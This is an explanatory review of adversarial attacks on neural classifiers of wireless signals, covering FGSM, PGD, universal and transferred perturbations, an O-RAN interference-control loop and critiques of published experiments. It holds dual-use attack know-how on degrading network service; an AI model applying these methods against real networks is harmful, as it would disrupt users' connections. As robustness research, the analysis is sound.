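# Adversarial attacks on neural classifiers of wireless signals and their effect on networks

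## Signal classifiers and the network decisions they feed

A wireless signal classifier is a program that labels a short stretch of received radio signal, or measurements derived from one. The label may name the signal's modulation, the device that sent it, or the interference that disturbs it. Most recent classifiers are neural networks, which are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. These are changes to the input, often small, that an attacker computes to make the model err. In *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024) used two standard methods of computing perturbations, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD), to reduce an interference classifier's accuracy from 98% to zero.

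In some mobile network designs, software acts on a classifier's labels automatically, for example by changing how fast a phone transmits. An attack on the classifier could therefore degrade phone service. But several steps must occur between a wrong label and a slow connection, and an experiment can confirm some of them without testing the others.

### From radio wave to classifier input

A transmitter carries data by varying the amplitude, phase or frequency of a radio wave, the carrier. The pattern of variation is the modulation. QPSK, a common one, switches between four phases and so conveys two bits with each symbol; 64QAM combines phase and amplitude into 64 distinguishable states and conveys six. A digital receiver measures the incoming wave at regular intervals and records two numbers each time. One is the component in step with the carrier (in-phase, I) and the other the component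 a quarter-cycle away from it (quadrature, Q). Together these I/Q samples fix the signal's amplitude and phase at each moment. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Revolution of Wireless Signal Recognition for 6G*, a survey of the field, write the nth sample as

r[n] = s[n] · exp(j(2πf·nT + Θ)) + w[n]

where s is the transmitted signal, f and Θ are the carrier's frequency and phase, T is the time between samples and w is noise. The classifier has only r and must say something about s. Reception is messier than this formula suggests. Oscillators drift, and reflections from buildings and vehicles add delayed copies of the signal, so that r is a filtered and slowly rotating version of s. O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016), in *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*, simulated all of these effects when they built their training data.

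Some classifiers take the raw I/Q samples as input. Others take a spectrogram, an image of the signal's power at each frequency over time, computed from short windows of samples. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026) states that spectrograms are easier to store and process than raw samples and suit models built for images, but lose some phase information. A classifier can also use key performance metrics (KPMs) instead of the waveform. These are measurements the network reports, such as signal quality or throughput, usually averaged over a time window for a user or a cell.

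The representations differ greatly in size. In the test network of Chiejina and colleagues, ten milliseconds of signal produced 76,800 I/Q samples, or 614,400 bytes, while a report of four KPMs took 20 bytes. Raw samples often stay at the base station, partly because of this volume and partly, as Mayhoub and colleagues note, for privacy, since users' data can be decoded from I/Q samples but not from a spectrogram. The base station's layout also limits what a central controller receives. If the lowest layer of signal processing is in the radio unit next to the antenna, as in a layout that the O-RAN Alliance has specified, the controller gets little besides KPMs. An attack on a spectrogram classifier in such a controller therefore assumes a different layout that passes I/Q data upwards.

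### What a convolutional network does with it

A convolutional neural network slides small filters over its input, multiplying a few neighbouring values at each position by learned weights and adding the products. Radio engineers had long designed similar filters by hand, called matched filters, whose output peaks when the expected symbol passes through. O'Shea and colleagues reasoned that a network could learn such filters from examples. They arranged 128 consecutive samples as two rows, one for I and one for Q. The first layer's filters, each three samples wide, ran along the rows separately and came to respond to edges and slopes in the signal. The second layer's filters spanned both rows. Two further layers combined the results into eleven scores, one for each modulation in the data set, and the highest score gave the label. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that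 grows as the network assigns less probability to the right answer.

The neural network reached 87.4% accuracy on simulated signals that ranged from far weaker than the noise to far stronger. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a short stretch of 8PSK, which uses eight phases, may happen to contain only four of them and is then indistinguishable from QPSK. Such a classifier makes mistakes even without an attacker, so a wireless network that relies on one must already tolerate some.

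The interference classifier of Chiejina and colleagues applies the same principle to images. It passes a grey spectrogram of 128 by 128 pixels through four convolutional layers and outputs two scores, one for a clean signal and one for a disturbed signal. Their KPM version stacks fifteen successive reports of four metrics into a list of 60 numbers and feeds them to a fully connected network with 6,546 parameters, compared with 163,922 for the image model. The designers kept both models small because they must return an answer to the wireless network in under a second.

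### What the labels are for

Modulation recognition is the oldest of these tasks in the research literature and the least connected to everyday mobile traffic. The receiver must identify a signal's modulation without any prior information about the signal, which is useful for intercepting military communications, managing shared spectrum and detecting abnormal transmissions. In an ordinary link, the transmitter sends the modulation type to the receiver as part of the protocol. Zhang and colleagues suggest that automatic recognition could make this step unnecessary, but as long as a system keeps it, fooling a modulation classifier does not stop the intended receiver from decoding its data.

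Device identification recognizes a transmitter by its fingerprint, the traces that small manufacturing imperfections in its filters, oscillators and clocks leave in the signal. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) lists these traces, which include a small offset in carrier frequency and an imbalance between I and Q. Conventional identification decodes a packet and reads the identifier from its header. Fingerprinting uses the signal itself, so a monitor can identify or authenticate devices that do not cooperate, as *From Identification to Discovery* (2026) explains. An error admits an impostor or shuts out a legitimate device.

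Spectrum sensing determines whether a channel is occupied, so that a secondary user can transmit where the licensed user is silent. The classical method adds up the received energy and compares it with a threshold. *Self-Adaptive and Robust Federated Spectrum Sensing without Benign Majority for Cellular Networks* (2025) cites an experiment in which this method was right about 60% of the time and learned detectors were nearly always right. A missed detection causes the secondary user to transmit on top of the licensed one, while a false alarm leaves a free channel unused. Because a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish these errors, researchers report two figures, which *AI-Driven Spectrum Occupancy Prediction Using Real-World Spectrum Measurements* (2026) defines as the probabilities of declaring a channel occupied when it is occupied and when it is idle. The right balance between them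 depends on the application, as *Integrated Radio Sensing Capabilities for 6G Networks* (2025) notes.

Interference classification is the task most closely connected to mobile service. Zhang and colleagues describe it as identifying the type of interference, such as a jammer that overpowers the signal or a deceptive one that imitates it. In the Open RAN experiments, the classifier mostly just detects whether interference is present. A mobile network can respond to the result in several ways, but the most important one here is changing the data rate.

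### MCS, BLER and throughput

Every transmission in a mobile network uses a modulation and coding scheme (MCS), which sets how many bits each symbol carries and what share of those bits is data. The remaining bits are redundancy that lets the receiver correct errors. The 5G table used in *Cross-Layer Optimization and System-Level Design of Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026) numbers its schemes from 0 to 28, and a higher number means more data per symbol and less protection against errors. The block error rate (BLER) is the share of data blocks that arrive with errors, and throughput is the amount of data that gets through per second.

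*SALAD* (Wiesmayr, Maggi and colleagues, 2025) expresses the trade-off as an expected efficiency, defined as the data rate of the chosen scheme multiplied by (1 − BLER). For example, a scheme that carries four data bits per symbol and loses a tenth of its blocks delivers 3.6 bits per symbol, while one that carries five and loses half of them delivers only 2.5. Lost blocks also cause delay because they need retransmission, and TCP, the protocol behind most internet traffic, treats such losses as a sign of congestion and slows down further. Operators commonly aim for a BLER of about 10%.

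The standard method of holding that target does not use a classifier. The receiver reports whether each block succeeded, and the base station adjusts its estimate of signal quality. With a target BLER of τ, a success raises the estimate by τ/(1 − τ) times the amount by which a failure lowers it. At τ = 0.1 that is one-ninth, so the estimate holds steady when nine blocks succeed for each one that fails. When interference makes blocks fail, the estimate drops and the base station moves to a more robust scheme. If a network also uses an interference classifier, the effect of a wrong label depends on whether the label overrides this existing response to interference.

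### One control loop from start to finish

Such overriding can happen in the controller of an Open RAN (O-RAN), a mobile network architecture with open interfaces, in which third-party software can help control base stations. The O-RAN Alliance, a standards body founded in 2018, defines two RAN intelligent controllers (RICs). One works on time scales above a second and hosts rApps, applications that set policy. The other, the near-real-time RIC, runs loops of between 10 milliseconds and one second and hosts xApps, which send commands to base stations. Gopal, Garey and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Adversary-Resilient Interference Management in O-RAN* that the Alliance's own use cases include interference detection, which uses data such as signal quality, modulation and coding scheme, throughput and block error rate. That use case covers interference within and between the cells of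 a coordinated network, but not malicious transmitters.

An xApp and a base station communicate through the E2 interface. *Intelligent Closed-loop RAN Control with xApps in OpenRAN Gym* (2022) describes the three types of message they exchange. The xApp requests data with a subscription, the base station sends the data in an indication, and the xApp sends its command back in a control message.

Chiejina and colleagues built a simplified version of this loop around their interference classifier, with real radio transmissions between one user device and one base station. The base station buffers recent I/Q samples and, at the controller's request, sends the last ten milliseconds of them to the RIC. There, a separate program converts them into a spectrogram and stores it in a database that all xApps share. The classifying xApp fetches the latest spectrogram, labels it and passes the label to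 a policy controller, which sends the command to the base station. If the label is "no interference", the base station uses the highest MCS it can. If the label is "interference", it switches to adaptive MCS, which adjusts the rate to the conditions. The KPM version follows the same steps using reported metrics instead of samples.

| Step | Spectrogram version | KPM version |
|---|---|---|
| Receive data from the base station | 272.0 ms | 52.39 ms |
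| Forward data for processing | 132.68 ms | 0.023 ms |
| Process and store in the database | 97.02 ms | 1.07 ms |
| Run the classifier | 44.03 ms | 2.35 ms |
| Send the decision to the base station | 0.033 ms | 0.013 ms |
| Total | 545.7 ms | 55.84 ms |

Both totals fit within the one-second limit, but a spectrogram is about half a second old by the time the base station acts on it. The KPM version computes ten times faster but uses older data. Its training reports arrived every half second to a second, and at that rate fifteen stacked reports cover seven seconds or more. MCS is also one of the four metrics, so the loop's own commands feed back into the classifier.

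Parts of this arrangement are specific to the experiment, since the researchers modified the base station's open-source software themselves to let it switch between fixed and adaptive MCS. *xDevSM* (Feraudo, Maxenti and colleagues, 2026) lists different standard control actions for open-source base stations: changes to a connection's quality settings, quotas of radio resources, and handovers between cells. The MCS loop has nevertheless become a common test case, and Gajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, attacked both versions of the classifier without knowledge of the model.

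### Two levels of success and the premises between them

An attack succeeds at the classification level when it makes the classifier give wrong labels. Researchers measure this by the classifier's accuracy or by the share of attempts that succeed. An attack causes network-level disruption when users get worse service, which is measured by throughput, block error rate (BLER), delay and lost connections. Classification-level success leads to network-level disruption only if five conditions hold.

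1. The label flips. A perturbation of permissible size must exist that moves the classifier to a wrong answer, and often to a particular wrong answer. In the loop above, the attacker wants "no interference" while a jammer is transmitting.
2. The perturbation reaches the classifier. An attacker with write access to the shared database can alter the model's input directly. An attacker with a radio has to send the perturbation through reflections, drifting oscillators and noise, and it must then survive the conversion into a spectrogram or a set of KPMs.
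3. It arrives in time. The xApp fetches the newest entry, and changing an entry after that has no effect. Chiejina and colleagues found that PGD, run for five steps, reduced throughput slightly less than the single-step FGSM, and they put this down to the extra time it took.
4. The decision changes. Some xApps do little more than keep a record: the one in *SAJD* (2025) logs whether interference was present, and control of the MCS is a possible use of its output. Where the xApp does issue a command, the base station can answer with a failure message. The O-RAN design also provides for a component that settles conflicts between xApps, although *Understanding O-RAN* (2022) noted that the Alliance's open-source controller did not yet include it.
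5. Traffic suffers. An overconfident MCS costs little when the interference is weak. Chiejina and colleagues state that they set their jammer to a high gain so that misclassification would do significant damage.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. A perturbation that always fools the classifier on stored samples may not work after transmission, and a wrong label that arrives on time may not change the MCS. A drop in throughput during an attack also does not prove that a wrong label caused it, because jamming and perturbations sent by radio also disturb the signal directly.

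## How FGSM and PGD change a classifier's decision

A gradient-based attack keeps a network's weights fixed and changes the input to increase the loss, until a wrong label has the highest score. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, describe such attacks on radio classifiers as the inverse of training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on fixed examples. Both use backpropagation, which works back through the layers to calculate how strongly each weight or input value affects the loss. FGSM does this calculation once, while PGD repeats it.

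### The fast gradient sign method

Let x be the input, a list of d numbers such as pixel brightnesses or I and Q values, and let L(x, y) be the loss for the correct label y. The gradient ∇L is another list of d numbers, g₁ to g_d, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as the matching input value increases. For a small perturbation δ,

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

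This is a linear approximation, because it assumes that the slope stays the same as the input moves. Suppose the attacker may move each value by at most ε. The product g₁δ₁ can then be no larger than ε times the absolute value of g₁, and it reaches that maximum when δ₁ has size ε and the same sign as g₁. The same holds for every other value. Because moving one value does not use up the allowance of another, the attacker does best by moving all of them the full distance. The result is FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived from this approximation:

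x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

If the loss gradient for three input values is (0.5, −0.02, 0.1) and ε = 0.01, FGSM changes the values by (+0.01, −0.01, +0.01), and the predicted rise in the loss is 0.01 × 0.62 = 0.0062. The second value changes as much as the first but contributes only a twenty-fifth as much to that rise.

For logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve, FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to raise such a model's error rate on handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. For a neural network, FGSM's perturbation is optimal only as long as the linear approximation holds.

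### A limit on total power

A radio transmitter faces a different constraint. It has a certain amount of power and can spread it evenly over the samples or concentrate it on a few. The limit therefore applies to the sum of the squares, δ₁² + … + δ_d² ≤ P. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, call this the natural choice for wireless communication because it accounts for the perturbation's power. A large move in one value now leaves less for the others, so the attacker should spend most where the gradient is largest. The linear approximation rises furthest when the perturbation points exactly along the gradient:

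δ = √P · ∇L / ‖∇L‖

Here ‖∇L‖ is the gradient's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing the gradient by its length leaves only its direction, and √P sets the size of the perturbation. The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* calls the same method "Fast Gradient L2".

In the three-value example, the FGSM perturbation has a total power of 3 × 0.01² = 0.0003. A perturbation with the same power along the gradient changes the values by about (0.0170, −0.0007, 0.0034) and gives a predicted rise of 0.0088, 43% more than FGSM's. The first value changes by more than FGSM's limit of 0.01.

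An attack can exceed its power budget if a limit on total power is mistaken for a limit on each value. *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (Yuan and Sahay, 2025) studies transmitters that perturb their own signals to hide their identity from eavesdroppers. It sets a total power budget P, but the sign version of its attack moves every value by √P. Each signal has 256 samples, or 512 I and Q values, so the perturbation has 512 times the permitted power, an excess of 27 decibels. Moving each value by √(P/512) would meet the budget.

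### Targeted and untargeted attacks

The attacks so far are untargeted: they raise the loss for the correct label and accept whatever wrong label results. In a targeted attack the attacker picks the wrong label, y_target, and lowers the loss for it. The step must then go against the gradient, which requires a minus sign:

x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇L(x, y_target))

Chiejina and colleagues state that their targeted attack minimises the loss for "no interference", but they print its formula with a plus sign, which would make the perturbation lower that label's probability. The plus sign is presumably a misprint.

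With only two labels, targeted and untargeted attacks give the same perturbation on any input that does not already have the target label, because the two probabilities add up to one and lowering one raises the other. The difference matters with three or more labels. The classifier in *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* (Sapavath, Kim and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a clean signal from two kinds of interference, and the base station has a countermeasure for each kind. An untargeted attack may make the classifier mistake one kind of interference for the other, which still triggers a countermeasure. The attacker must target the "clean" label to prevent any response.

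Targeting usually makes the attack harder. Flowers and colleagues note that for modulation classifiers the difficulty depends heavily on which two modulations are involved. Sadeghi and Larsson used targeted attacks to find the smallest perturbation that would cause any error. For each label, they computed the normalised gradient, then repeatedly halved a range of perturbation sizes to find the smallest one that changed the classifier's answer. They kept the label that needed the least power. FGSM always uses the largest perturbation allowed, even when a smaller one would change the answer.

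### Why many small changes add up

A linear classifier shows why the direction of a perturbation matters. Its score is a weighted sum of the inputs, w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d, and its label depends on whether the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose every weight is either +m or −m, and an attacker who knows the weights moves each input by ε in the direction that raises the score. Each of the d terms then grows by εm, so the score rises by εmd.

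Random noise of the same size moves each value up or down by ε with equal chance, so most of the effects on the score cancel. The average shift is zero, and the typical shift, measured by the standard deviation, is εm√d. The aligned perturbation therefore moves the score εmd / εm√d = √d times as far as the noise typically does.

| Classifier input | Number of values, d | Aligned shift relative to random noise, √d |
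|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram of 128 × 128 pixels | 16,384 | 128 |
| 128 I/Q samples | 256 | 16 |
| 15 reports of 4 KPMs | 60 | about 7.7 |

With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.01, the aligned perturbation shifts the spectrogram classifier's score by 1.64, while random noise typically shifts it by 0.013. To match an aligned perturbation, noise would need √d times the amplitude, or d times the power. An input of 128 I/Q samples has d = 256 values, so noise would need 256 times the power, which is 24 decibels more.

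FGSM does best when the weights are equal. If a few weights dominate, most of the small changes to the input have little effect and the ratio falls below √d. For the fixed-power attack, the ratio is √d whatever the weights. Correspondingly, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that random noise must with high probability be roughly √d times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change a linear classifier's label. They extended the proof to nonlinear classifiers only where the decision boundary, the surface in input space at which the label changes, has little curvature.

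The ratio in the example compares two shifts, but whether either one flips the label depends on how far the score was from the threshold. In the experiments of Chiejina and colleagues, the KPM classifier's accuracy fell to 3.7% at ε = 0.1, almost as low as the spectrogram classifier's, although the KPM input had 273 times fewer values. The example also keeps m fixed as the input grows, but in deep networks the size of the weights changes with the size of the input. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard architectures before training, the sum of the gradient's absolute entries grows as √d. FGSM's predicted effect on the loss therefore also grows as √d, more slowly than the example's εmd.

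A deep network's gradient also changes as the input moves. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this matters little, because designers build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they follow different linear functions in different regions of input space. If the explanation were right, an input and its FGSM version should lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and the network was less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. This casts doubt on the explanation more than on the attack, which works as long as the slope at the starting point is a useful guide to where the loss is higher.

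### Decibels, I/Q samples and pixels

Radio engineers state an attack's strength as a perturbation-to-signal ratio in decibels, which is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the perturbation's power divided by the signal's power. At −20 dB, the perturbation has 1% of the signal's power. Because power is proportional to the square of amplitude, it has 10% of the signal's amplitude. At −10 dB, the perturbation has 10% of the power and about 32% of the amplitude.

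Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on the noise. Sadeghi and Larsson treat a perturbation as practically unnoticeable if it is no stronger than the noise. In decibels, the perturbation-to-noise ratio is the perturbation-to-signal ratio plus the signal-to-noise ratio. A perturbation 20 dB weaker than the signal therefore has a tenth of the noise power when the signal-to-noise ratio is 10 dB, and ten times the noise power when the ratio is 30 dB.

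For raw I/Q samples, ε translates directly into power. FGSM moves both I and Q by ε, so each complex sample moves by √2·ε. If the signal's average energy per symbol is 1 and the receiver takes k samples per symbol, Flowers and colleagues obtain

ε = √(10^(−R/10) / 2k)

where R is the signal-to-perturbation ratio in decibels. With eight samples per symbol and R = 20 dB, ε is 0.025.

No such formula exists for ε on a spectrogram's pixels, because several processing steps separate them from the waveform. The conversion to a spectrogram discards the phase, and Chiejina and colleagues then resized the image and converted it to greyscale. The radio power that a pixel change represents depends on these steps and on the pixel's original value. If brightness from 0 to 1 covered a range of 100 dB, for example, raising a pixel by 0.03 would double the power at that time and frequency. Doubling it takes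 a lot of power where the signal is strong and almost none where the band is empty. Darkening a pixel means cancelling part of the signal already there, so a transmitter would have to match its phase. Because neighbouring pixels come from the same or overlapping stretches of signal, some patterns of pixel changes correspond to no waveform.

Two Open RAN papers describe ε in terms of power, which can mislead readers. Sapavath and colleagues call it the attack's "power level" but define it as the percentage by which each pixel may change. Chiejina and colleagues, who varied ε from 0.01 to 0.1, call it a power scaling factor. In both experiments a malicious xApp edited stored data, so the attack involved no transmitted power, and a small ε does not imply that a weak radio signal would have the same effect. For KPMs, ε is a change to reported figures such as throughput and has even less to do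 with power. A small ε also does not guarantee that a person would miss the change. Chiejina and colleagues found that their altered spectrograms were visibly different at ε = 0.03.

### Projected gradient descent

PGD replaces FGSM's single step with a series of smaller ones. The attacker chooses the step size α and the number of steps N.

1. Start from the original input x, or from a random point within ε of it.
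2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip the result: any value that is now more than ε from its original goes back to the limit.
5. Return to step 2 until N steps are complete.

In symbols, each round computes

xₙ = clip(xₙ₋₁ + α · sign(∇L(xₙ₋₁, y)))

where the clipping keeps every value between x − ε and x + ε. For images, the attacker also keeps each pixel within its valid range. The method has "descent" in its name because raising the loss is the same as descending its negative. A targeted version uses the loss for the chosen label and subtracts the step.

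If a pixel starts at 0.50, with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, three upward PGD steps bring it to 0.53. A fourth would take it to 0.54, but clipping returns it to 0.53. If the gradient for that pixel then changes sign because the other pixels have moved, the next step lowers it to 0.52. FGSM would have moved the pixel to 0.53 in one step and left it there.

The N steps must together be long enough to reach the limit ε, so the step size α must be at least ε/N. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which made PGD the standard test of robustness, used steps somewhat larger than this minimum. It took 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3 on handwritten digits, and 7 steps of 2 with ε = 8 on small colour photographs with brightness measured from 0 to 255.

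Under a limit on total power, the attacker steps along the normalised gradient and, whenever the perturbation exceeds the limit, scales all of it down by the same factor instead of clipping individual values. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) uses a related scheme that divides the power P over E steps. Each step has length √(P/E), and the attacker recomputes the gradient after each one. Because a transmitter can send only one perturbation at a time, the attacker transmits the sum of the steps. This sum would have E times the permitted power if all the steps pointed the same way, so the attacker rescales it to power P before sending it.

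### Where a single step stalls

FGSM calculates the slope of the loss at one point and then moves the full distance ε. If the loss surface is curved, the loss may rise over the first third of that distance and then fall, ending no higher than it began. PGD would change direction after its next gradient calculation. For small ε, Mądry and colleagues found that the loss was often linear enough for FGSM and PGD to reach similar results.

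The gap between FGSM and PGD is largest for networks trained on FGSM examples as a defence. Such training can reduce the loss on these examples by making the network robust, or by bending the loss surface near each training example so that the local slope no longer leads to damaging perturbations. The second effect is called gradient masking. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated it on a large image classifier. A one-step attack achieved on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack achieved on the ordinary network, and 7% on a version trained against one-step attacks. Gradients were on average larger in the defended network (0.17 against 0.10), but they pointed in directions that did not help the attacker. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient made the one-step attack much stronger. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial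 Training* (2020) reports that FGSM raises the loss about as much as PGD early in such training, and far less later.

PGD can also lower accuracy more than FGSM on ordinary networks. When Sapavath and colleagues attacked their interference classifier with increasing ε, PGD reduced its accuracy to zero by ε = 0.04, whereas FGSM levelled off at 25% with four labels and 33% with three. They interpret these figures as random guessing. But the labels were equally common in their data, so FGSM may instead have made the classifier give every input the same label, which would result in the same accuracy.

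PGD can also miss the worst perturbation, because it climbs to a nearby peak of the loss and a higher one may exist elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The peaks it found were far apart but very similar in height, with no outliers. The researchers concluded that other methods based only on gradients were unlikely to do much better, but acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could exist. A classifier that withstands FGSM may therefore still be easy to fool, while resistance to PGD is much stronger evidence of robustness, though not proof.

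### Universal perturbations

FGSM and PGD as described require the exact input, because the gradient differs from one input to the next. A universal perturbation removes this requirement. The attacker computes it once from a sample of typical inputs, then adds it to whatever arrives later. The attack can succeed if the gradients at different inputs point partly in the same direction.

Sadeghi and Larsson search for that direction with principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the line along which data points vary most. They compute the normalised gradient at each of N sample inputs, stack these gradients as the rows of a table and take the first principal component. This component, scaled to the permitted power, is the universal perturbation. Because a principal component defines a line but not which way to move along it, the attacker must still test which of the two opposite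 directions raises the loss.

The older method takes far longer because it goes through the sample inputs repeatedly and computes a separate perturbation for each. It also fooled the modulation classifier less often in Sadeghi and Larsson's simulations. Their universal perturbation was nearly as effective after a random time shift, so the attacker did not need to align it with the signal.

Universal perturbations can also be targeted. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* proposes steering the classifier towards whichever label is likely to degrade the network most. The attack uses a perturbation computed in advance because the near-real-time controller's deadline may leave too little time to compute one for each input.

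### Transfer from a surrogate model

FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks because computing the gradient requires the model's weights. An attacker without the weights can train a surrogate, another model for the same task, and compute the perturbation on that. The perturbation often fools the target too, which is called transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues saw transfer as support for their linear explanation, since models that learn similar linear functions from similar data would be vulnerable to perturbations in the same directions. Sadeghi and Larsson used a fully connected network as a surrogate for a convolutional modulation classifier, and the universal perturbation computed on the surrogate worked about as well as one computed on the target.

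The attacker needs data to train the surrogate. Sadeghi and Larsson had the target's training data. In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, the attacker instead observes the victim application's inputs and the labels it returns, and trains the surrogate to reproduce those labels. The attacker does not need the probabilities behind the labels.

An attack usually weakens when it is transferred to a model other than the one used to compute it. Tramèr and colleagues computed one-step perturbations on the image classifier Inception v3, which mislabeled 69.6% of the altered images. A related network, Inception v4, mislabeled 39.2% of the same images. They note that iterative attacks cause more errors than one-step attacks on the model used to compute them, but transfer less well. An attacker who has only a surrogate may therefore do better with FGSM than with PGD.

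Perturbations can fail to transfer at all when the target model uses a different representation of the signal. Yuan and Sahay computed perturbations against a device-identification model that used I/Q samples and tested them on an eavesdropper's model that used spectrograms. The eavesdropper identified trusted devices about as well as the intended receiver did. Their mathematical argument assumes that the perturbation's energy falls mainly outside the middle frequencies, which the spectrogram model relied on most, and this was true of perturbations designed for the I/Q model. An attacker who knew that the target used spectrograms could compute the gradient through the conversion and place the energy where that model is sensitive.

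## What a fall in accuracy shows

Most published attacks on wireless classifiers take place entirely on a computer. The researchers add a perturbation to recorded or simulated signals, run the classifier on the altered copies and count the wrong labels. This tests the first of the five premises, that a perturbation of permissible size changes the label. How much it proves depends on what the researchers compare the result with, and on the variation lost when they average the results into a single accuracy figure.

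### Early attacks on modulation classifiers

Later studies followed the approach that Sadeghi and Larsson took in 2018. They used RML2016.10a, a public dataset of 220,000 simulated signals that covers 11 modulations at 20 signal-to-noise ratios, from −20 to 18 dB. They trained VT-CNN2, a convolutional network designed by O'Shea and colleagues, on half of the signals and tested it on the other half.

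The white-box attack computed a separate perturbation for each signal. Once the perturbation was about as strong as the noise, the network mislabelled every signal at all three plotted signal-to-noise ratios. At a ratio of 10 dB, such a perturbation has a tenth of the signal's power. A universal perturbation with a tenth of the signal's power cut accuracy by half, and computing it from 50 sample signals took 0.3 seconds.

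In *Black-box Adversarial ML Attack on Modulation Classification*, Usama, Qadir and Al-Fuqaha (2019) attacked classifiers trained on the same collection without using their weights. They queried the target, trained a surrogate on its outputs and applied the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label. They then gave the target only the altered signals that had fooled the surrogate. Performance fell by 60% for both a convolutional target and an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the samples in order and retains information from earlier ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers selected the signals in this way and do not report the perturbations' power. A reader therefore cannot tell whether plain noise of the same strength would have done similar damage.

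### Reducing the attacker's knowledge

An attacker may know a network's type but not its weights, or its layers but not their sizes. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024) tested several such cases in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*. Besides VT-CNN2, they attacked four networks that identify a signal's protocol. The data for these four were 15,000 windows of simulated Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G signals, each 512 I/Q samples long, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 dB. Three recurrent networks labelled about 91% of the clean windows correctly. The fourth network, which was convolutional, labelled 97% correctly but did worst under FGSM with ε above 0.1.

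PGD lowered accuracy more than FGSM at every ε from 0.05 to 0.3. DeepFool steps towards the nearest decision boundary until the label changes. With perturbations about 12 dB weaker than the signal, it reduced a recurrent network's accuracy to 8.1%, compared with 12.8% for FGSM.

These figures are for an attacker with full knowledge of the target. An attacker who knew the network's design, but trained a copy from different random starting weights, reduced accuracy to 19.7% with FGSM. An attacker who did not know the type of network, and used a convolutional surrogate against the recurrent target, reduced it only to 48.4%. Missing knowledge weakened DeepFool more than FGSM. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler explain that DeepFool relies on the exact position of the decision boundaries, which a surrogate reproduces only roughly. Even the attacker who used the wrong type of network trained it on the defender's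 own data. In a separate test, the attack remained effective when the attacker had the right design but different training data.

On VT-CNN2, ordinary FGSM left accuracy at about 40% under conditions in which Sadeghi and Larsson had reduced it to zero. They tried every wrong label and adjusted the step length, which explains part of the difference. The two experiments also modelled noise differently, so their figures are not directly comparable.

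The protocol data included each protocol in only one configuration: Wi-Fi with BPSK (a two-phase modulation), LTE with 64QAM and 5G with QPSK. The networks may have learned to tell these configurations apart rather than the protocols in general, and this shortcut could make them easier to attack.

### Fingerprints and jammers

More recent experiments use real transmitters but still alter the signals after recording them. For *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), Ma, Zhang and colleagues recorded ten devices that use LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio technology for sensors, from two metres away with a clear line of sight. They collected 36,000 training packets from each device, converted them into spectrograms designed to cancel the effects of the radio channel, and trained a convolutional network and two recurrent ones, an LSTM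 and a GRU. All three identified more than 92% of packets correctly on later days.

At a perturbation-to-signal ratio of −54 dB, FGSM made the convolutional network misidentify 87.2% of packets, and PGD made it misidentify 96.2%. At −30 dB, PGD reduced the network's accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2%. The two PGD results are slightly inconsistent, because 5.2% accuracy means the network misidentified 94.8% of packets, slightly fewer than at the far lower power.

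Ma and colleagues added the perturbation to the finished spectrogram, so their ratio of −54 dB appears to compare spectrogram values, not transmitted power. If it did compare transmitted power, the perturbation would have four millionths of the signal's power.

Sagduyu and Erpek (2024), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense for LoRa Device Identification and Authentication*, used raw I/Q samples, for which the perturbation-to-signal ratio does describe signal power. Their convolutional network told two LoRa devices apart from only 32 samples with 90.6% accuracy. FGSM made it wrong 98.7% of the time, but with a perturbation that had half the signal's power (−3 dB).

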